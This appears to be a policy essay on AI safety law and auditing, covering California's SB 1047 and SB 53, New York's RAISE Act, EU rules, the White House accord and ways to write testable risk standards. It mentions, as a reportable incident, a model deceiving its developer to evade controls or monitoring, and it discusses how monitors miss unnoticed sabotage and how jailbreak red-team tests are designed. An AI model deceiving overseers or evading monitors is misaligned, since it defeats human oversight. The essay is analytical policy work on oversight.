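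One of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, conceded part of this. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the fund, explains that the August amendments let developers specify their tests before release instead of before training, because it "might not be possible to specify tests upfront".

So the public argument was largely about a standard the bill did not contain. Its actual standard had a gap, but a smaller one than the bill's opponents described.

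### From assurance to care

The same amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin says this was because models can behave unexpectedly and "not all potential harms could be foreseen". This is close to the hypothesis about overstrict standards, since a supporter of the bill gave the limits of knowledge as a reason for weakening it. But sponsors have a motive to make their concessions sound principled, and Brookings thinks the misrepresentations probably played a role.

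The change based the duty on a developer's conduct rather than its knowledge. A company that ran every sensible test and still could not tell whether its model was dangerous would have failed the June text, but could have argued that it met the August one. Courts would have considered the quality of its safety protocol and how well it had investigated the risks.

Tort law, which covers compensation for harm, already required AI developers to take reasonable care, and judges have interpreted that standard for centuries. Brookings expected the new wording to reduce rigour in safety but increase legal certainty.

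Brookings considers a different amendment the most significant. Anthropic had asked that the attorney general be able to sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent, and the final bill included this limit. A company could then have skipped its safety tests and paid no penalty, as long as its model caused no harm and no imminent danger.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and he thought smaller models could prove just as dangerous. The bill's requirement had changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" about six weeks earlier, so the original wording can't have been the direct cause of the veto. No company had tried to supply the assurance and failed, either. The case is a weak test of the hypothesis, and politics explains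 more of it than measurement does.

### Write, implement, comply with, publish

California enacted a successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

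| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047, final bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care | Publish a framework and comply with it |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fines for a breach that neither harms nor endangers anyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |

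SB 53 does not require a developer to show that its model is safe. A company has to "describe" its thresholds, but it can meet that requirement even if the thresholds are lax. The phrase "due care" remains only in the opening findings, where legislators observe that collective safety will depend partly on such care.

In one respect SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, because the state can fine a company for ignoring its own framework even if no harm has occurred. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding labour.

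Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Developers can meet this duty with the available evidence more easily than a duty to prove safety, because they have to report only what they discover. A year without reports may therefore mean only that developers did not notice any incidents.

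### New York and Illinois

New York reached nearly the same result in a different way. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She was objecting to vagueness rather than strictness, though a vague duty can worry companies just as much if they have to guess how much proof a court will want.

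MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Hochul had threatened to replace the bill's entire text with California's law or veto the bill. The compromise amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it with one built on transparency and reporting. The new article adopts California's verbs, "write, implement, comply with" and publish.

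The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York gave its financial regulator broad power to write detailed rules, so the law could become more demanding without another vote. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is similar to the other two laws but also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits.

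### Two kinds of caution

SB 53 rewards careful wording in two ways, and only one of them is good for safety.

The law bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that announces "no risk" after a few hundred test prompts reveal no problems is therefore taking a legal risk. Reporting the number of prompts and what they could have missed would be safer and more useful to readers.

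Unfortunately, the duty to comply with one's own framework may well encourage companies to make vaguer promises. If one company promises to test its models every month and runs eleven tests in a year, while another promises to test "as appropriate" and runs four, only the first has broken the law, although it did almost three times as much testing.

The law requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. At least on paper, this makes it illegal to delete a promise silently. But the law doesn't require the justification to be a good one, and it does less to prevent a company from quietly reinterpreting a promise, which can leave the text unchanged.

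OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how this might matter. Some Astra training continued in August 2026. If the Preparedness Framework counts as OpenAI's framework under the law, its promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model had legal force at the time, and the attorney general could at least have asked whether OpenAI complied. If OpenAI had promised only to "adjust development as appropriate", the attorney general would have had no specific commitment to ask about.

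### Have companies softened their frameworks since?

Some companies have weakened their safety promises, but it is hard to attribute this to the law. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause and moved many of its strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change since February 2025, seven months before California enacted the law, and the company gave other reasons for it, though a lawyer worried about SB 53 might have advised the same change.

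OpenAI's 2025 rewrite also came before the law, by about five months. xAI is a better fit, at least on timing. It kept its two numerical limits when it updated its framework for SB 53 in December 2025, then dropped both in June 2026, by which time breaking them could have led to a fine. The new framework did not explain the change, although xAI may have explained it elsewhere. By contrast, Google DeepMind raised one of its security standards in April 2026.

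Companies were loosening their promises before anyone could fine them for breaking one, so the law cannot have started the trend, though it may have sped it up. To find out, researchers would need to see companies' internal legal advice or compare these companies with developers that the law does not cover. The small fines make a strong effect less likely, unless companies worry more about the embarrassment of a lawsuit than about the money.

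### Europe's question: what risk is acceptable?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Developers who sign the chapter on safety and security agree to set out levels of risk, define which are acceptable, and justify their choice. They must leave a safety margin and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

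The European code therefore keeps a stop rule, which requires signatories to say at what point they would stop. SB 53 has no such rule, so a Californian developer could comply by publishing a framework under which it never has to stop.

Under both the American and European laws, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, but European officials can challenge its reasons. They can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million. The threat of such fines gives developers more reason to take the duty seriously, but also more reason to avoid precise promises.

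The code does not solve the measurement problem. A safety margin means little unless someone knows roughly where the danger begins, as Anthropic found with its sixfold buffer. xAI's June 2026 framework, which borrowed much of the code's terminology, dropped two limits that outsiders could check and relied on the company's own judgment instead. Officials may see more detail than the public does, but when a rule requires companies to justify a judgment, the public may still not see the number behind it.

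### Auditors with no agreed criteria

California and New York rely on a developer's own account of its safety work, with the threat of a fine for lying. The White House has since asked for outside checks. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

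- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work;
- a committee of independent directors that oversees the rest.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation, though Trump called it morally binding. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes the accord's call for "robust internal controls", another phrase that will need interpretation.

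In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order is a little odd, since the companies must hire the auditors a month before the standards are due. The standards are also internal, so an auditor may end up checking a company against rules the company wrote itself.

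Official criteria might have helped, but an auditor can hardly give the public a meaningful opinion based on criteria that the public is not allowed to read. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not disclosed the document or the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked for the framework's release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

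What an auditor can conclude depends on the question:

| Question | Is there an accepted way to measure it? | Strongest honest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company run the tests it promised? | Yes, from its records | Reasonable assurance |
| Did staff answer safety alerts on time? | Yes, from a sample | Reasonable assurance |
| Does a monitor catch sabotage? | Only for attempts that testers plant | A report of what they planted and what the monitor caught |
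| Is the risk of catastrophe acceptable? | No | No audit opinion |

If an auditor checks 60 alerts at random and finds that staff answered every one within the deadline, the auditor can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that staff answered fewer than about 5% of all alerts late. But nobody can draw a random sample of real sabotage attempts, because the ones that matter most are those nobody noticed.

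Settling for limited assurance would not solve the problem in the last row, because the accounting rules require suitable criteria for that too. Accountants can instead perform agreed-upon procedures, which means they carry out specified checks and report the results without giving an opinion. For questions about catastrophic risk, that is probably the most an honest auditor can offer now.

In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. The comparison works for records and procedures but less well for safety, because accountants start from detailed rules on what a company's books should show. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement about the key AI risks and calls it "notoriously difficult"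 to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

### Draft standards for the audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, which defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, described there as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, take less on trust and examine the whole company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The proposal recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and describes the top two as not yet feasible.

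This scale measures how much an auditor can verify, not how safe a model is. An auditor at the highest level could be sure that a company had hidden nothing and still not know whether its model was dangerous, if the company didn't know either. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's. That would make it harder for a company to choose an easy test, but two auditors could then reach different conclusions about the same model.

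Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define auditors' qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An audit firm might even review controls it had helped design. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that careful firms need protection from undercutting by careless ones. Both writers work in auditing and would gain from rules that favour established firms, but the danger they describe is real when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

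The final version of SB 1047 would have addressed some of this by requiring a state agency to write binding rules on auditors' independence and letting the attorney general seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms.

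Some commercial standards already exist. Desai describes a new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. The service combines an established examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This gives auditors something definite to check, but a business buying an AI agent needs different information than a government worried about catastrophe does.

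Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes its models and software. They think findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If an Illinois developer had its yearly audit in January and released a substantially different model every three months, the findings about its model would lapse by April under that rule, but the law would not require another audit until the following year.

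## Ways to write a standard that evidence can meet

Drafters have at least six ways to give auditors criteria that evidence can meet. They can limit the risk itself, compare it with a baseline, require certain practices, or ask for a safety case that an outsider judges. They can also require safeguards whenever nobody can rule out the danger, or allow a limited release that widens as evidence accumulates. Most standards combine several of these.

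### A limit on the risk itself

The most direct standard sets a maximum probability for a defined harm. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) looked at the limits that other industries and governments set for single events that kill many people. In one survey they cite, the maximum tolerated frequency of events with 1,000 or more deaths ranged from one in 10,000 a year down to one in 10 billion. Levels considered "broadly acceptable" are usually 100 times lower. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues tentatively suggested that AI companies choose a figure from the survey's range. A model whose risk before safeguards exceeded that figure would need Anthropic's ASL-4 protections, and one whose risk was lower but above a hundredth of the figure would need ASL-3 protections.

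No track record could show that a company had met a limit of less than one catastrophe in 10,000 years. By the rule of three, that would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. The evidence has to come instead from a risk model, which breaks the path to a catastrophe into steps and estimates the probability of each.

This method works better for hacking than for biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts estimating the risk of cyberattacks can draw on decades of breach reports and lists of known flaws, while experts on biological weapons must reason about attacks that have never happened. The paper describes a framework from the research group SaferAI that relies on Delphi panels, in which experts give estimates, see the others' answers and revise their own. The framework also uses language models to simulate experts, then draws many random values from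 the estimates to show how uncertain the result is. For hacking, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked causes whose probabilities analysts update as evidence comes in. The paper also says that a number is useful only if it triggers a decision.

Critics reply that estimates of rare catastrophes are too uncertain to serve as limits. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 a year, and three experts put the risk at one in 100, one in 20,000 and one in a million. The average is about one in 300, or 34 times the limit, but the median is one in 20,000, half the limit. Whoever chooses how to combine the estimates decides whether the model passes. This limit clearly fails the test in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which says a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators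 with the same resources would agree on the result.

The experts may also leave out the scenario that matters. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that current risk analysis is weak mainly because analysts cannot list the catastrophes they should assign probabilities to, since many are "not only unobserved but unanticipated". It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group price them, as an insurer would, but acknowledges that this would not eliminate the ambiguity.

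These objections seem to be good reasons not to use expert estimates as the only binding limit, especially in biology, but they are weaker reasons to publish no figure at all. A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, and without a figure outsiders can't tell what it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies state the most risk they will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. It scored OpenAI's framework at 20% on this point, giving partial credit for its definition of severe harm. A published estimate with a wide range would at least show which assumptions the decision depends on.

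### Comparison with a baseline

A drafter can compare a new risk with one that people already live with instead of saying how much risk is acceptable. For example, in 2023 Anthropic tentatively planned to place a model at ASL-4 for misuse once AI posed about as much risk in some field as all other sources combined.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues object that the baseline may be very high. They cite research that puts the chance of a biological catastrophe at around one in 100 a year, which is 100 times the most lenient limit in their survey. The baseline can also change, and a company can pick whichever study suits it. If one study puts the baseline at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, a rule that lets AI match the baseline allows ten times as much added risk under the first as under the second. Anderson-Samways and colleagues would rather cap the added risk itself, for example at 0.01 percentage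 points, so that the limit doesn't depend on which study is right. Someone must still estimate the added risk, so the measurement problem remains.

Baselines work best for harms that are common and that somebody already counts. Car crashes meet both conditions.

### Required practices and safety cases

Officials can check required practices from records, which is why the rules for aircraft software and the 1990 limits on factory emissions rely on them. But a developer can complete every step and still release something dangerous. Anderson-Samways and colleagues therefore want companies to keep adding protections until the risk falls below a set threshold, instead of stopping at the end of a checklist, but that again requires someone to measure the risk.

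A list of practices makes most sense where experts agree on what to do and companies are not doing it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, separate such failures of implementation from problems without scientific consensus. They report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A standard could require a list of possible misuses now, but it could not sensibly require a complete one, because methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

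A safety case gives the developer more freedom to choose the argument and the evidence, and a reviewer decides whether they support the claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to estimate how much confidence to place in one such argument, that a model was unable to help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify that confidence, although trying to do so could improve the case.

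Some of the difficulty comes from combining probabilities. Suppose an argument needs five claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, confidence in the conclusion is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It could be as low as 75% if no two claims can be false at once. An executive who reads five reassurances at 95% may well not realise that there is almost a one-in-four chance that at least one of the claims is false.

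Barrett and colleagues suggest using language models as a Delphi panel to rate the most basic claims, which would make the ratings easier to reproduce. But the ratings can still be wrong, since models trained on similar text may share mistakes. Their proposed method for deciding which possible flaws in the argument to investigate first looks more useful.

The reviewer also needs enough access to disagree. Anderson-Samways and colleagues want outsiders to check individual test results as well as the test methods.

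### Safeguards when nobody can rule out the danger

A default rule can require only that testers could not rule out danger, which is much easier to show than the danger itself. Anthropic took this approach to biological weapons risk in 2025, and OpenAI took it to Astra's hacking ability in 2026.

Whether such a rule lasts probably depends on how much the default costs. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, and a response would prevent it nine times in ten. Filters costing $50 million would be worth having if the chance of catastrophe exceeded about one in 1,800, while a long pause costing $20 billion would be worth it only if the chance exceeded about 22%. Being unable to rule out the catastrophe is a good enough reason to use the filters, but few companies would accept it as a reason to pause.

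The standard should also specify what evidence is enough to rule out the danger. Otherwise, whoever judges the evidence can avoid the default, as Anthropic's leaders could under the October 2024 policy.

### Driverless cars and gradual release

Some evidence exists only after release. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety relative to American drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

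| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended pilot schemes, along with rules designed from the start to change as evidence came in.

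Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded city by city. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an early comparison, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. By 56.7 million miles, researchers could break the results down by type of crash.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average drivers would have had on the same streets, or about three instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 183 instead of about 1,024.

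These are the company's own calculations, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety on about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars' crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

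Even this comparison took a lot of judgment. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and decided that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough to count. The study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

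Waymo's record still cannot show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. Its total is close to 275 million miles, but that distance would be enough only if there were no deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo says it has not driven enough to test for a difference. The miles also cover many versions of the software, so they are weaker evidence about the newest one.

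The figures also don't cover freeways. ABC News reports in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 because its cars kept entering active construction zones. In one case, three cars drove into the same zone. Waymo said the incidents the department flagged had caused no collisions or injuries, which means crash statistics would not have revealed the problem.

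Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department made the change by adding a restriction to Waymo's permit. Taxi service on ordinary streets continued. To return to freeways, the company must supply sufficient evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. An agency can realistically apply this default rule because it withdraws only the permission that the evidence no longer supports.

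Gradual release also depends on someone checking that repairs work. The construction-zone incidents continued after earlier restrictions and fixes. On 6 November federal regulators began examining whether a 2025 software update had prevented Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, and most of the reported incidents came after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

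AI developers can copy the method for harms that are small, visible and reversible at first. A bad car crash kills a few people, and the company can then recall the fleet. But nobody can recall stolen model weights, and a catastrophe may come without smaller accidents first as a warning. A small early release also attracts few attackers, so a clean record among trusted customers is weak evidence of what will happen when everyone has access.

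### Rewriting "no risk of catastrophe"

Anthropic's 2023 promise not to deploy a model "until thorough red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe" left almost everything undefined. A version that evidence can meet has to cover one danger at a time. Suppose a company wants to give 500 vetted laboratories access to a model's advanced biology functions, which it blocks for everyone else. It could promise this:

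> We will open these functions only while we can show, with 95% confidence, that an attacker of the kind defined below succeeds in no more than 1% of attempts.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A laboratory employee with a biology degree, an ordinary account, 20 hours and every published jailbreak |
| Success | A complete answer to any question on a secret list of dangerous ones, as judged by outside experts |
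| Sample | 300 attempts by 300 people who do not share what they learn |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or sooner if the company changes the model or its safeguards, or if someone finds a jailbreak that works |
| Default rule | The functions stay blocked if any attempt succeeds, if testers complete fewer than 300, or if the result expires |

Probes that build on each other count as a single trial, so each attempt is one person's whole campaign. The test would take 6,000 hours, about three years of one person's work, which a large company can afford.

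If all 300 attempts fail, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1% per attempt

A 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were 1% or more, the test would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the model has a 95% chance of being safe.

What the result supports depends on how many people will try:

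| Serious attempts in 90 days | Successes to expect at a 1% rate | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 300 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 100 | Almost certain |

If the company has good reason to expect no more than 20 serious attempts from vetted laboratories, it could defend giving those laboratories access to the functions, provided that it watches for misuse and a single dangerous answer would probably not cause a catastrophe. The same result does not support a public release that might attract 10,000 attempts. If one dangerous answer in 1,000 led to a catastrophe (an invented figure), 100 dangerous answers would carry about a 10% risk of one.

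Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 by testing alone would take about 30,000 attempts without a successful attack, or 300 years of one person's work. Adding a second safeguard could take less work. If a monitor misses no more than 1% of the attacks that get past the first safeguard, the combined rate is at most one in 10,000. But testers would have to switch off the first safeguard to get enough successful attacks to test the monitor, and a single jailbreak might defeat both safeguards.

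The promise also needs a rule about retesting. A model with a true rate of 1% passes about one time in 20. A company that ran the test ten times without fixing anything would have about a 40% chance of at least one clean result, so companies should have to publish every round and show what they changed in between. The test would also wrongly fail a model with a success rate of one in 1,000 about a quarter of the time.

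The new promise is much weaker than the old one, because it covers only one kind of attacker and one kind of harm, and it allows some attacks to succeed. A company that made this change should say so and admit that it could not establish the original claim, since otherwise it would be quietly reinterpreting its promise.

### Keeping a goal that nobody can reach

There is a good case for keeping a standard's original wording as a stated goal. If the standard requires only what current tests can show, developers have little reason to invent better tests, and readers may mistake compliance for safety. The goal records what safety would require and makes the developer explain the shortfall, so that the public does not have to prove a danger.

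Strict demands have sometimes had this effect. Under pressure from regulators, plastics makers found ways to remove nearly all of a carcinogen from their products, and Anthropic built its classifiers to meet a standard it had set before it knew how to meet it. But those demands turned out to be achievable, so they are better evidence for setting difficult goals than for setting impossible ones.

Waymo already separates its safety goal from its release standard. It says it is committed to Vision Zero, a movement that aims to eliminate serious and fatal injuries on the roads, but its test for releasing new software is the "absence of unreasonable risk". If release had required zero injuries, Waymo could never have put its cars on the road, and by the company's figures hundreds more people would probably have been hurt.

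The obvious danger is that a goal without a duty costs nothing. A company can advertise the goal and follow only the weaker rule, much as legislators could take credit for an "ample margin of safety" while leaving the hard choices to the EPA. A text can make that harder by attaching duties to the gap between the two:

> Our goal is that no model we release helps anyone cause a catastrophe. We cannot currently show that any model meets this goal, and we do not claim that ours do. Our binding duty is to keep the biology functions blocked unless the 300-attempt test supports unblocking them. Every six months we will publish what the test cannot show, what we spent on better tests and what we learned. Each year an outside reviewer will decide whether better methods justify a stricter test. If the review does not take place, we will block the functions.

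Only the second paragraph depends on a safety test, and the company can meet it or fail it. The third is easy to check from records and could also include the ambitious but achievable intermediate targets that Karnofsky favours. Under the Delaney Clause, each improvement in chemistry automatically tightened the ban, whether or not this made anyone safer. Under this standard, a better test would lead to a stricter duty only after someone had considered whether it should.

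The arrangement still relies on a reviewer whom the company cannot easily replace, and on the company not rewriting the duty when it becomes inconvenient. Careful drafting cannot secure either condition, though a law or a contract might.
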